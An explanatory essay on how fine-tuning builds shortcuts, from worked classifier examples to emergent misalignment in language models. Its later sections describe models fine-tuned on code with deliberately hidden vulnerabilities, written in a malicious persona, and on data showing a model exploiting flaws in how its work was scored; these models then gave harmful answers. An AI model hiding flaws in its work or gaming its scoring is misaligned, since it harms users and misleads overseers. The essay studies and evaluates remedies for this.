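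Cohen-Wang and colleagues came closest to comparing a skewed copy with a clean one. They fine-tuned CLIP to recognise blond hair on the whole of CelebA, and it was hardly more robust than models trained from scratch. They then fine-tuned it on just 64 images, made up of 32 portraits and a copy of each with the hair recoloured to the opposite class, so that nothing else about a face could predict the label. This second model had high accuracy and was much more robust, even though all 64 images showed women and the group at risk was blond men. Since both copies started from the same pretrained weights, pretraining alone can't explain the difference. The datasets also differed enormously in size and variety, so the experiment doesn't isolate the correlation as strictly as a matched clean copy would, although having fewer and less varied images would normally be a disadvantage for the clean set.

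## How fine-tuning a classifier builds a shortcut

Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights during fine-tuning, can build a shortcut even when a core feature predicts every label correctly. A model with two weights is enough to show how.

### The first step of gradient descent

Suppose that a pretrained network reduces each picture of a bird to two numbers, and the task is to tell ducks (y = +1) from hens (y = −1). The core feature x_c describes the bird's shape and always equals 0.5y, so it is never wrong. The shortcut feature x_s describes the background. It equals 2y in 95% of the training pictures and −2y in the other 5%, which are the counterexamples. Fine-tuning adds a final layer with one weight per feature:

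score = w_c·x_c + w_s·x_s

The model predicts "duck" if the score is positive. Both weights start at zero, and the loss on one picture is the logistic loss:

ℓ = log(1 + exp(−y · score))

A step of gradient descent on that picture, with step size η, changes the weights by

Δw = η · σ(−y · score) · y · x, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The factor σ is near 1 for a picture the model gets badly wrong and near 0 for one it gets confidently right. At the start every score is zero, so σ is 0.5 for every picture and they all count equally. Averaged over the training data, the first step is η/2 times

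core: 0.5

shortcut: 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.8

A duck on a lawn might have x_c = 0.5 and x_s = −2. Without the common factor η/2, the shape adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the score and the background subtracts 1.8 × 2 = 3.6, so the model misclassifies the duck as a hen.

The size of a feature matters twice here, because it determines both how far the weight moves and how much the feature then contributes to the score. For a core feature of size c and a shortcut of size s that agrees with the label in a share p of the examples, the model gets the counterexamples right after one step only if

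c² > (2p − 1) · s²

With c = 0.5 and s = 2, about 47% of the pictures would have to be counterexamples. If the two features were the same size, any nonzero share would be enough.

Later steps slowly undo the damage. The model soon gets the ordinary pictures confidently right, so their σ shrinks, while the counterexamples keep a σ near 1 and pull the shortcut weight back down. With a step size of 1, the shortcut weight peaks at about 1.3 after some ten steps, then declines while the core weight grows. The model takes roughly 95 steps to classify the counterexamples correctly. Until then, training accuracy stays at exactly 95%, the level it reached after the first step, so someone watching only the accuracy would think that training had finished almost at once.

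### What happens if training never stops

When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually approaches the maximum-margin solution. This is the smallest set of weights for which y · score is at least 1 on every example. The ducks and hens impose only two different constraints, one from the ordinary pictures and one from the counterexamples:

0.5w_c + 2w_s ≥ 1

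0.5w_c − 2w_s ≥ 1

Adding the two constraints gives w_c ≥ 2, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are w_c = 2 and w_s = 0, so the shortcut gets no weight. The 95% doesn't appear in the calculation because the constraints depend on which kinds of picture exist, not on how many there are of each.

So in this example the shortcut survives only because training stops. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) analysed nearly the same dataset and proved that the shortcut's contribution to the score, relative to the core feature's, shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. It shrinks more slowly when the correlation is stronger. For the ducks and hens, the shortcut's contribution settles at ½ ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 1.47, while the core feature's grows roughly like ln t. The core feature's contribution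 would take more than 20 million steps to reach ten times the shortcut's.

Nagarajan and colleagues also proved that with the exponential loss, which is slightly different from the logistic loss, the shortcut's contribution never exceeds 1.47. This bound doesn't hold for the logistic loss, and in the example the contribution rises to about 2.6 before it falls back.

Researchers tested the effect on neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images, added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other, and trained a network on both. For a second network, they duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicating images adds no new information and doesn't change the maximum-margin solution, yet the second network relied more on the spurious feature. This held for both handwritten digits and small photographs.

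### When even the limit keeps the shortcut

In real data, unlimited training may not remove the shortcut either. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that a classifier needs larger weights to separate more examples with the same margin. They didn't explain why, but suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare and difficult cases. Separating the whole dataset with core features alone therefore takes larger weights than using the shortcut for the ordinary examples and the core features mainly for the few counterexamples. The maximum-margin solution has, by definition, the smallest weights that separate the data with a given margin, so it can still use the shortcut.

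Let r be the size of the core-only weights needed for the counterexamples divided by the size needed for all the examples. If the shortcut feature is ±1, then, apart from some small constants,

1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, the shortcut weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, so an example with a margin of 1 is misclassified. In the two-number example, r is 1 because the counterexamples are exactly as hard to separate by shape as the other pictures. The upper bound then gives w_s = 0, as before.

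These two causes need different remedies. Longer training helps with a shortcut that gradient descent picked up early and hasn't yet lost, but it can't help if the solution that training converges to also contains the shortcut. Tu and colleagues found that training BERT for longer improved its performance on counterexamples, which fits the first cause.

Nagarajan and colleagues trained their networks from scratch. Fine-tuning differs because pretraining has already set the size of each feature reaching the new final layer, and because the layers below usually also keep changing.

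### Easy features need less evidence

No single number gives the "size" of a feature in a large network, but how easily a classifier can extract the feature plays a similar role. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts with a puzzle about BERT. After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT predicts that "the lawyer followed the judge" entails "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two sentences share all their words. It relies on this overlap even though other researchers had recovered who did what to whom from its representations with over 90% accuracy, and about 10% of the MNLI pairs with full overlap are counterexamples to the shortcut.

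Their explanation combines two quantities. The first is extractability, or how easily a classifier can learn a feature from the model's representations. It is measured by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to send the feature's value for every example to a receiver who already has the representations and trains a classifier on them as the values arrive. The MDL is low when the classifier learns the feature quickly and accurately. The second quantity is the evidence against a shortcut, which is the share of training examples that have the spurious feature without the core feature. They predicted that the easier the core feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the less of this evidence a model would need.

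Lovering and colleagues first tested this on sequences of ten numbers, using a small network with no pretraining. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. They varied the core feature, which determined the label, and replaced between 0% and 50% of the 200,000 training sequences with counterexamples.

| Core feature | MDL of the core feature (thousands of bits) | MDL of the spurious feature |
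|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| It begins with a repeated number | 175.74 | 0.42 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242.20 | 0.37 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 397.64 | 0.37 |

When the label depended on the presence of a 1, which is as easy to detect as a 2, the network made no errors on counterexamples when they made up 0.1% of the data. When the label depended on the first and last numbers being equal, the network still made mistakes on counterexamples when they made up a large share of the data. The inequality for the ducks and hens gives the same pattern, with hardly any counterexamples needed when the features are equal in size and nearly 47% needed when the core feature is small.

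They then fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 datasets generated from templates. In one, the core feature was subject-verb agreement, and the grammatical sentences also tended to start with certain words, such as "often". Relative extractability and evidence together were again a statistically significant predictor of how much the models used the spurious feature. However, template sentences are much simpler than real text, and real datasets have many spurious features at once. A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), reports the same preference when models are fine-tuned with rewards instead of labelled examples.

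Pretraining can help by making core features easier to extract, but this takes a lot of text. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) pretrained versions of RoBERTa on between one million and one billion words. It found that models with little pretraining already represented linguistic features and could use them when only those features fitted the fine-tuning data, but still strongly preferred a surface feature when it fitted the data equally well.

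In question answering, *Think Twice* (2023) found that fine-tuned models with more parameters and more pretraining data generally relied less on biased features, with exceptions such as RoBERTa-large on one of the biases. It also found that models fine-tuned on other datasets did better on those datasets but still relied on biased features more than people do, so better accuracy on new data is poor evidence that a model has stopped using a shortcut.

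Planted shortcuts, such as an artificial tint or watermark, are very easy for a model to extract. Experiments that use them may therefore greatly overestimate how many counterexamples a model needs to avoid relying on an accidental shortcut.

### Which layers change

In the example with two weights, the whole shortcut forms in the final layer because nothing else can change. In a real network, fine-tuning can alter every layer, and researchers disagree about where the important changes happen.

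Kumar and colleagues argued in 2022 that fine-tuning damages pretrained features. For example, suppose a tiny network has a pretrained feature that responds to a beak with a value of 1, in both photographs and drawings. The output is this response multiplied by a new final weight, which starts at 0.2, and the correct output is 1. If fine-tuning uses only photographs, gradient descent on the squared error, with small steps, increases both the final weight and the response to photographs until their product is 1. The weight is then about 0.79 and the response about 1.26. The response to drawings is still 1, because the data contained no drawings, so a drawing now gets an output of 0.79. Training the final weight alone first avoids this, because the weight rises to 1 and leaves no error that would change the feature.

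No spurious correlation was involved, so a copy fine-tuned on clean data would have the same distortion. The distortion can make a model fail on unfamiliar inputs as if it had learned a shortcut, which is another reason to compare the skewed copy with a clean one.

The opposite view is that the features mostly survive and the problem is only that the final layer weights them badly. Kirichenko and colleagues based deep feature reweighting (DFR) on this view in 2022. DFR keeps the fine-tuned network but retrains its last layer on data without the correlation. In the duck and hen example, this works from the first step, because if the background agrees with the label half of the time, the shortcut weight changes by 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, while the core weight still gets its 0.5. *LoRA Users Beware* (Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes DFR as highly effective when combined with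 a suitable architecture and suitable pretraining. Those conditions matter, since retraining the last layer was not enough for the self-supervised networks in *Views Can Be Deceiving*.

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much each part of a network contributes to a shortcut. They trained one network on clean images and another on skewed images, and built hybrids in which some layers learned from clean data and the rest from skewed data. They trained the networks in each pair side by side, so the layers could adapt to each other as they normally would. They measured all error rates on clean test images.

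Suppose the error rate is 10% for the clean network, 40% for the skewed one, and 25% for a hybrid whose lower layers learned from skewed data and whose final layer learned from clean data. Even with a clean final layer, the hybrid's error is 15 points above the clean network's, so 15 of the skewed network's 30 extra points come from what the lower layers lost. Tsoy and Konstantinov call this core feature forgetting. Now suppose a hybrid with clean lower layers and a skewed final layer has an error rate of 20%. The skewed network's error is 20 points higher than this hybrid's, although both final layers learned from skewed data. That difference is spurious feature encoding, the extent to which the lower layers increase the reliance of the layers above on the shortcut.

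They applied this to Waterbirds, CelebA, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs onto which they stamped handwritten digits that matched the class. They divided each of four image networks into six blocks of layers. In the networks fine-tuned from ImageNet weights, no single block accounted for the whole effect. Shallow layers contributed mostly to encoding the spurious feature, and deep layers mostly to forgetting the core features. The contributions of individual blocks didn't add up to 100%, so the interactions between blocks matter.

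The pattern varied a good deal. The dataset and network explained 87.0% of the variance in where encoding happened, and the frequency of the skew and the optimiser explained 62.3% of the variance in where forgetting happened. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that methods aimed at particular layers should be chosen to suit the dataset and architecture.

### Wrappers around intact abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They initially compiled some of these from a program instead of training them, so they knew exactly what those networks computed.

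In one experiment, a network that could already count one letter in a string, say "a", was fine-tuned to count another, say "b". The difference between the two counts was deliberately kept constant in the fine-tuning data, which created a spurious correlation. If every training string has three more b's than a's, the network can count the a's as before and add three. This gives the right answer on all of the fine-tuning data but the wrong answer on any string where the difference isn't three.

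Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper, a small transformation that fine-tuning adds on top of an ability left over from pretraining. They could often trace it to specific components in the second half of the network. Removing a few weights or neurons often restored the original behaviour, as did a little further training on the pretraining data. They found similar results in language models trained on simple children's stories.

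On this account, a model can acquire a new dependency without learning a new feature. A pretrained model can already recognise many of the spurious features in fine-tuning data, such as a background, a negation word or a person's gender. Fine-tuning then only has to connect the existing detector to the new label.

### How far these findings conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Jain and colleagues ask whether the network can still do what it did before fine-tuning, while Tsoy and Konstantinov ask how much skewed data worsens its performance on the new task. A network can keep an old ability even if it never properly learned, or partly lost, the features that the new task needs. The feature-distortion argument concerns inputs left out of fine-tuning, so it doesn't contradict either of them.

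DFR and the localisation study are harder to reconcile. DFR works only to the extent that the lower layers still represent the core feature, but Tsoy and Konstantinov found that layers below the last one contribute to forgetting it, on two datasets commonly used to test DFR. The strength of the skew may partly explain the conflict. In their weaker setting, 15 of every 16 training images came from a version of the dataset with a perfect correlation, and in the stronger one, 127 of every 128 did. With so few counterexamples, training does little to preserve or improve the network's core features.

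They also conflict with Jain and colleagues over how localised the change is, but the settings are very different. Jain and colleagues used short strings of symbols and a learning rate far below the one used in pretraining, while the other work used photographs and ordinary image classifiers. A low learning rate favours small changes, so wrappers may be less typical of fine-tuning that runs for longer or uses a higher learning rate. None of these studies varied the learning rate and the skew together on the same large model, which would be the obvious way to settle the disagreement.

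Retraining a fine-tuned classifier's last layer on balanced data takes little compute, and it can help diagnose a shortcut and may also fix it. If the classifier mostly stops relying on the spurious feature and stays accurate, the earlier layers still represented the core feature. Otherwise, the problem is in those layers or was inherited from pretraining.

### Balancing the classes can backfire

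People often fine-tune on datasets in which one class is much rarer than another, and compensate by showing the rare class more often or giving it more weight in the loss. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte et al., 2024) tested both techniques on four standard image and text benchmarks, and found that with either one, worst-group accuracy could fall during training until it was no better than without balancing.

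A plausible reason is that balanced classes can still contain very unbalanced groups. Suppose the rare class has 100 examples, of which 95 follow the correlation and 5 don't. Showing each example ten times gives 950 that follow it and 50 that don't, so the correlation is as strong as before. The 50 counterexamples are still only 5 different pictures, which a large network can memorise without learning the core feature.

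The alternative is to discard examples from the common class until the two classes are the same size. LaBonte and colleagues found that this sometimes works better, depending on how the groups are distributed. If most of the useful counterexamples are in the common class, discarding at random removes most of them. LaBonte and colleagues propose a mixture of the two approaches that can do better than either.

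They also found that larger pretrained models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, but only with suitable class balancing. Comparing small and large models without accounting for class balancing could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about scale.

Some groups may be harder to classify than others even when all have the same number of examples. LaBonte and colleagues found that, within a class, the features of minority groups had a covariance matrix with a larger spectral norm, meaning the examples are more spread out along their most variable direction. They suggest this as a possible source of the differences in accuracy. A more spread-out group would tend to have more examples on the wrong side of a boundary, but the association alone doesn't show that the spread causes the errors.

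### Injecting a token under LoRA

Mateos Salles and colleagues tested whether LoRA, which limits fine-tuning to a small low-rank change, also limits shortcuts. They inserted meaningless tokens (words or pieces of text) into the training examples of one class, using dates, country names and HTML tags. The training examples came from four kinds of data: film reviews from IMDB, financial statements, short biographies labelled by occupation, and multiple-choice questions from CommonSenseQA.

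They varied the share of examples modified in the chosen class (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%) and the amount inserted into each one (a single token, or enough to equal 5% or 10% of the text). The LoRA ranks were 1, 16, 32 and 64. The main models ranged from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, and an additional test used a model with 24 billion.

The film reviews showed the strongest effect. A model was trained with one date in every review of one class, then tested on 25,000 reviews from both classes, all with a date added. It assigned 24,686 of them to the class that had dates in training. When the dates were in the other class during training, the model assigned 24,488 reviews to that class. A model trained without the dates split the reviews 14,003 to 10,997.

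For most other experiments they report the difference in accuracy between test sets with and without the tokens. They call this "accuracy degradation", but it measures how much the tokens raise accuracy when they appear with the same class as in training. The table gives these differences, in percentage points, for IMDB at the higher dose, where half of the examples in one class contained tokens amounting to 10% of the example's length. The last column is for ordinary fine-tuning without LoRA.

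| Model | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake Arctic, 22 million | 20.14 | 8.26 | 6.97 | 4.61 |
| Snowflake Arctic, 335 million | 11.61 | 4.59 | 4.02 | 4.31 |
| OpenELM, 270 million | 18.51 | 1.90 | 1.70 | 1.46 |
| OpenELM, 3 billion | 8.64 | 2.03 | 1.19 | 14.79 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 1.38 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 6.23 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 | – |

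Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that a higher rank makes models more robust at high doses, but report that it makes them less robust at the low dose of a single token. For the 335-million-parameter model at that low dose, the gap rose from 0.67 points at rank 1 to 3.00 at rank 64 with country names, and from 0.74 to 2.84 with HTML tags. But it fell from 4.21 to 3.62 with dates, so the low-dose trend is inconsistent even within one model.

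The gap is also a difficult number to interpret, because it has a ceiling. The tokens can only raise accuracy on examples that contain them and that the model would otherwise get wrong. If a share q of one class has tokens and there are K classes, the average accuracy over the classes can rise by at most

q / K

With half of one class modified, the largest possible gap is 25 points on IMDB, 10 on the five-way CommonSenseQA and 1.8 on the task with 28 occupations. The smallest model's gap on CommonSenseQA was 10.04 at ranks 16 and 32, essentially the maximum. On IMDB, its gap of 20.14 at rank 1 implies that the date tokens changed its prediction from wrong to right on about 80% of the reviews containing them. Without a date, the model apparently assigned most reviews of that class to the other one.

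A small gap is more ambiguous, because Llama 3 may have ignored the dates or may have classified nearly every review correctly without them, leaving little for the dates to improve. The same problem affects the comparison of ranks, since an adapter with a higher rank may learn the task faster. Training for longer had a similar effect to raising the rank. The smallest model's gap at rank 1 fell from 20.14 points after 500 steps to 6.95 after 5,000 and 5.27 after 30,000. Putting the tokens on the wrong class, as in the experiment with 25,000 dated reviews, would distinguish the two explanations.

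The figures also don't show that LoRA is especially vulnerable, despite the paper's title. Full fine-tuning produced much larger gaps than LoRA in both 3-billion-parameter models, and gaps similar to those from rank-64 LoRA in two of the three smaller models. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had a gap of 12.3 points under LoRA, so size alone did not reliably protect a model.

The experiment is also a severe test because the tokens went into only one class. Apart from any dates already in the reviews, no training example had the token and the other label. In Lovering and colleagues' terms, there was no evidence against the shortcut at any dose, and the token was extremely easy to extract. Their results suggest that a few counterexamples could have made a large difference. Most accidental correlations are not this one-sided, although leftover markup from a single source might well be.

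Having a language model paraphrase the examples beforehand reduced the manipulation's success rate from 50.1% to 18.8%. Paraphrasing usually removed markup and stray punctuation, but it tended to leave dates and country names because they can seem like part of the text's meaning.

*When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, an undergraduate thesis by the same first author (Mateos Salles, 2026), extends the injections to images and reports that models trained like CLIP largely resist them under LoRA. This seems to contradict Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who found that CLIP had no special protection against a spurious tint. Mateos Salles attributes the resistance to the contrastive objective, which trains the model to match each image with its text and penalises it for relying on the injected feature. If that is right, the protection comes from the objective used during fine-tuning, and it could disappear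 when someone fine-tunes the same pretrained network as an ordinary classifier.

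## How fine-tuning a text generator ties a task to an unrelated trait

A classifier picks one label from a short list. A text generator writes its answer token by token, and fine-tuning treats every token of the example answer as a label. For a prompt x and an example answer y, the usual loss is

ℓ = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}), summed over the tokens of the answer.

A model lowers the fine-tuning loss by matching anything that makes the example answers predictable, including their content, tone, length and politics. If the tax advice in a dataset comes from a forum whose members often complain about the government, the model lowers the loss by learning to complain as well as by learning the advice.

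Spurious features can therefore appear in the prompt, as they would for a classifier, or in the answers. For example, a prompt may have a sentence pattern that happens to go with questions about geography, while an answer may show a persona or a political slant. Researchers can't add a trait of the answers to an input or remove it, so the counterfactual edit doesn't apply. Instead, they ask the model about unrelated subjects before and after fine-tuning and compare how often the trait appears.

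### Insecure code and the curator's choices

The best-known example is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions about ethics, history or personal problems, although the training data contained only code.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a common cause, the curator's intent (C). According to the paper, GPT-4o wrote the insecure code under instructions to hide subtle vulnerabilities as a malicious actor would. Those instructions determined the task T (writing insecure code) and gave every example the same trait S (the persona of someone hiding bad intent). Every example contains both T and S, and none includes C, so the examples don't determine which of the two the model is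 supposed to learn.

To explain why the trait spreads, they write the model's answers as a mixture over personas p:

P(y | x) = Σ_p P(y | x, p) · P(p | x)

A pretrained model gives each persona p a weight P(p | x) that depends on the prompt x. A child's question mostly brings out a teacher, while a security question mostly brings out an engineer. Fine-tuning on the insecure code shifts weight towards the malicious persona, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues say this happens for every prompt. As a made-up example, if that persona's weight on a history question rises from 0.1% to 5%, and the persona gives a harmful answer 80% of the time, harmful answers to history questions become about four percentage points more common.

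The main evidence for the curator's role is a control experiment by Betley and colleagues. They kept the insecure code but framed the examples as educational, and the broad misalignment did not appear, so insecure code alone is not enough to cause it. This control corresponds to the clean copy in the three-way comparison, though it replaces one framing with another instead of removing the trait.

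The equation explains very little by itself, because it is the law of total probability and holds for any model that can be described in terms of personas. The explanation depends on the claim that fine-tuning shifts the personas' weights on every prompt. A model that was malicious only when writing code would fit the training data equally well, and the account doesn't explain why fine-tuning should produce the broader change.

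### Looking for the trait in the weights

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also propose a way to find the trait without knowing in advance what it is. They treat the LoRA update ΔW at each weight matrix as proportional to the sum of the gradients g_i from the N training examples, and split each gradient into a trait part and a task part:

g_i = g_i^S + g_i^T

They then make three assumptions. The trait must be coherent, so that its part of the gradient always has the same form and only its strength α_i varies:

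g_i^S = α_i · u_S v_Sᵀ, with α_i > 0

The unit vector v_S picks out a signal in the layer's input, and the layer's output moves in the direction u_S in response.

The task's gradient is μ_T plus noise that averages out. The task must be complex, meaning that the strength of μ_T must be spread about evenly across r_T directions, so that no single direction is stronger than ‖μ_T‖/√r_T. Insecure code, for instance, includes SQL injection, buffer overflows and hard-coded passwords, and each supposedly has its own direction.

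Finally, the trait must be improbable under the pretrained model. They express this by requiring the average strength ᾱ to be much larger than both ‖μ_T‖ and the noise, τ/√N. They reason that a pretrained model can already write code, so learning the task takes moderate gradients, but it assigns a low probability to a programmer being malicious, and safety training has lowered that probability further.

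Under these assumptions, the trait should dominate the update. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into rank-one pieces, ordered by size, and the largest piece of ΔW gives a pair of vectors u₁ and v₁. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that

|u₁·u_S| · |v₁·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ_T‖/(ᾱ√r_T) − O(τ/(ᾱ√N))

where 1 would be a perfect match. If the trait is four times as strong as the task and the task has 25 directions, the match is at least 0.9 in a large dataset. If the two are equally strong and the task has only four directions, the bound is 0 and guarantees nothing.

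The theorem establishes that the largest piece is the trait if the trait dominates, but not whether the trait does dominate. A narrow task or a shared format, such as answering in code, could also produce the largest piece. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the directions and judging whether they are worth removing, which brings back some of the human supervision that the method was meant to avoid. The sum of gradients also only approximates a whole training run, because gradients shrink as the model learns, as they did for the ducks and hens.

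They report the distribution of singular values for two of their three experiments. The largest value accounted for an average of 60.2% of the variance in one and 63.4% in the other, and was 2.3 and 2.8 times the second largest, respectively. The values then declined smoothly. This fits one dominant trait but doesn't identify the trait.

### Concept ablation and GRASP

Casademunt and colleagues introduced an earlier remedy, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), in 2025. They look for a direction d in the model's activations that represents the unwanted concept, and remove it throughout fine-tuning by replacing each activation h with h − (h·d)d. This requires someone to recognise the concept first. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also object that ablation removes the concept altogether, even where it is useful in the pretrained model. For example, a model that reviews code for signs of sabotage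 needs some representation of malice.

Their own method, GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns), leaves the activations alone and restricts what fine-tuning can change. It starts with an ordinary LoRA fine-tune, from which they keep only the vectors u and v at each weight matrix. They then return to the pretrained model and fine-tune it again on the same data, but subtract one component from every gradient:

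g ← g − (uᵀgv) · uvᵀ

If u and v are both (1, 0) and the gradient has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), the new gradient has rows (0, 1) and (0, 1). The quantity uᵀWv then stays at its pretrained value. GRASP therefore keeps fine-tuning from creating or amplifying a dependency on the trait in that direction, but it would leave an inherited one in place.

They prove that the projection removes at most a share of the task's gradient on the order of 1/√r_T, or about a fifth with 25 directions. The optimiser then rescales gradients, which could put some of the removed component back. In the one model they checked, the share of the update along the forbidden direction fell from 0.718 to 0.015 on average.

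### Insecure code and bad medical advice

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter coding model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then asked it eight general questions, 100 times each, and tested its performance on the task with 1,000 coding prompts. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote vulnerable code on these prompts 39.9% of the time. One comparison method uses the same projection as GRASP but takes its direction from answers that a judge has labelled as misaligned or not. One version of CAFT finds its directions with principal component analysis (PCA), and the other uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

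| Method | Misaligned, requiring coherence | Misaligned, no such requirement | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | – | 84.8% |
| CAFT with SAE | 2.4% | – | 87.3% |
| Labelled direction, 1 pass | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, 2 passes | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

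The two figures for ordinary fine-tuning, 4.0% and 59.1%, come from different scoring rules. Both rules count an answer as misaligned if an AI judge scores its alignment below 30. The stricter rule, from Casademunt and colleagues, also requires a coherence score of at least 50. The other doesn't filter out incoherent answers or answers that consist of code. So most of the answers counted in the 59.1% were probably garbled text, or code in reply to an ordinary question. The medical experiment below supports this, because its training data contain no code and the two rules give similar figures, 2.7% and 2.5%.

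The 4.0% figure is the better estimate of how often the model was malicious, so GRASP had much less malice to remove than the drop from 59.1% suggests. The result also makes it less certain what the top direction represented, because blocking it eliminated the incoherent answers along with the malicious ones. It may have represented a general habit of answering in code, either in addition to a malicious persona or instead of one.

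GRASP still has the best results in the table. After three passes, it wrote vulnerable code nearly as often as the ordinary model and gave no misaligned answers by either rule. With the labelled direction, misalignment returned when training continued. However, GRASP needed more training than the labelled version and had learned less of the task after two passes. Zero misaligned answers out of 800 would normally rule out a rate above about 0.4%, but these answers came from eight questions asked 100 times each, which is weaker evidence than 800 different questions.

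The second experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 7,049 conversations in which an assistant gives subtly wrong medical advice in a friendly, confident tone. Misaligned answers to general questions fell from 2.7% with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.5% with GRASP, or from roughly 20 answers to four. A judge also scored from 0 to 5 how closely the medical answers followed the instructions behind the original data, and the ordinary and GRASP models both scored 2.28. Fine-tuning with GRASP's direction removed from the activations gave more misaligned answers than GRASP, 1.3%, but a better task score, 2.85. Removing the direction only when the model was answering gave 0.3%, but the task score fell to 1.18 and the model refused 65 of the 800 questions.

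### Financial advice from Reddit

The third experiment is the closest to ordinary practice, because people wrote the text for their own purposes. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues took 16,358 posts from 43 financial forums on Reddit and used GPT-4o to classify them by political leaning. They imposed a 70/30 skew by keeping all 2,385 right-leaning posts and adding 1,022 neutral ones. They fine-tuned the same small model on this mixture and had it write about subjects such as immigration, healthcare and gun control.

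| Model | Political score | Financial content (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Ablation during fine-tuning | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Ablation when answering | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.397 | 0.99 |

The paper describes the political score as the probability of a right-leaning answer, and reports that GRASP more than halved the drift while improving performance on the task. But that improvement is only relative to ordinary fine-tuning, which cut the financial content score from 1.69 to 0.77. GRASP recovered 0.22 of the 0.92 points lost, so the model before fine-tuning was still the better choice for anyone who wanted substantive financial advice with less political drift.

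The political score is also hard to interpret. As the paper describes it, the judge scores a right-leaning answer as 1, a left-leaning one as 0, and a neutral or mixed one as 0.5. A model with 10% right-leaning, 43% left-leaning and 47% neutral answers would score about 0.34. If the left-leaning share fell to 15% and the neutral share rose to 75%, the score would rise to about 0.47 with no increase in right-leaning answers. When asked about the role of government, the ordinary fine-tuned model did complain in at least one answer of legislators forcing Americans into socialism, but the average scores can't show how common such partisan answers were.

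The experiment also lacks a copy of the model fine-tuned on politically balanced posts, so it can't show how much of the 0.137 rise came from the political skew and how much from training on Reddit posts of any kind. GRASP moved both scores back towards the pretrained model's, which gentler fine-tuning might also have done. To check this, one could stop ordinary fine-tuning early, when its content score is still 0.99, and see whether its political score is higher than GRASP's.

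### Asking for the trait during training

A much simpler remedy is to change the training prompts. In October 2025 two groups published a method called inoculation prompting. They add an instruction to the training prompts telling the model to show the unwanted trait, then leave that instruction out when they use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

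They then tried the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One was the insecure code, the second showed a model exploiting flaws in how its work was scored, and the third contained only odd tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction greatly reduced misalignment in all three, and the models still learned the narrow task.

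The wording of the instruction matters. On the insecure code, a prompt about subtle errors in the code worked, but a very similar prompt with no reference to errors did not. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish, although a parallel test with Alice, who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect. The instruction apparently has to bring out the trait through something the model has already learned.

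Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction of this kind makes the trait less surprising, so fine-tuning changes the model's general behaviour less. They explain the educational control in the same way. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues instead hold that the educational examples shifted the model towards the persona of an educator. A model that had really become more of an educator should be hard to turn malicious, whereas one that had learned to write insecure code only in a certain context might still misbehave when a prompt resembled that context. Tan and colleagues found that various system prompts could still bring out misalignment in inoculated models, and they saw similar patterns in models trained on the educational data. This favours their explanation, though they say some of the results remain mysterious.

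### Whether emergent misalignment is a shortcut

Emergent misalignment, which Gilligan-Lee and colleagues call shortcut learning, only loosely resembles shortcut learning in classifiers. The pneumonia detector could use the hospital in place of signs of disease, whereas the model fine-tuned on insecure code learns both a malicious persona and the ability to write such code. The persona also never varies within the insecure-code data, so it can't be correlated with anything there. The association appears only when one compares the dataset with other text, in which most programmers are not hiding anything.

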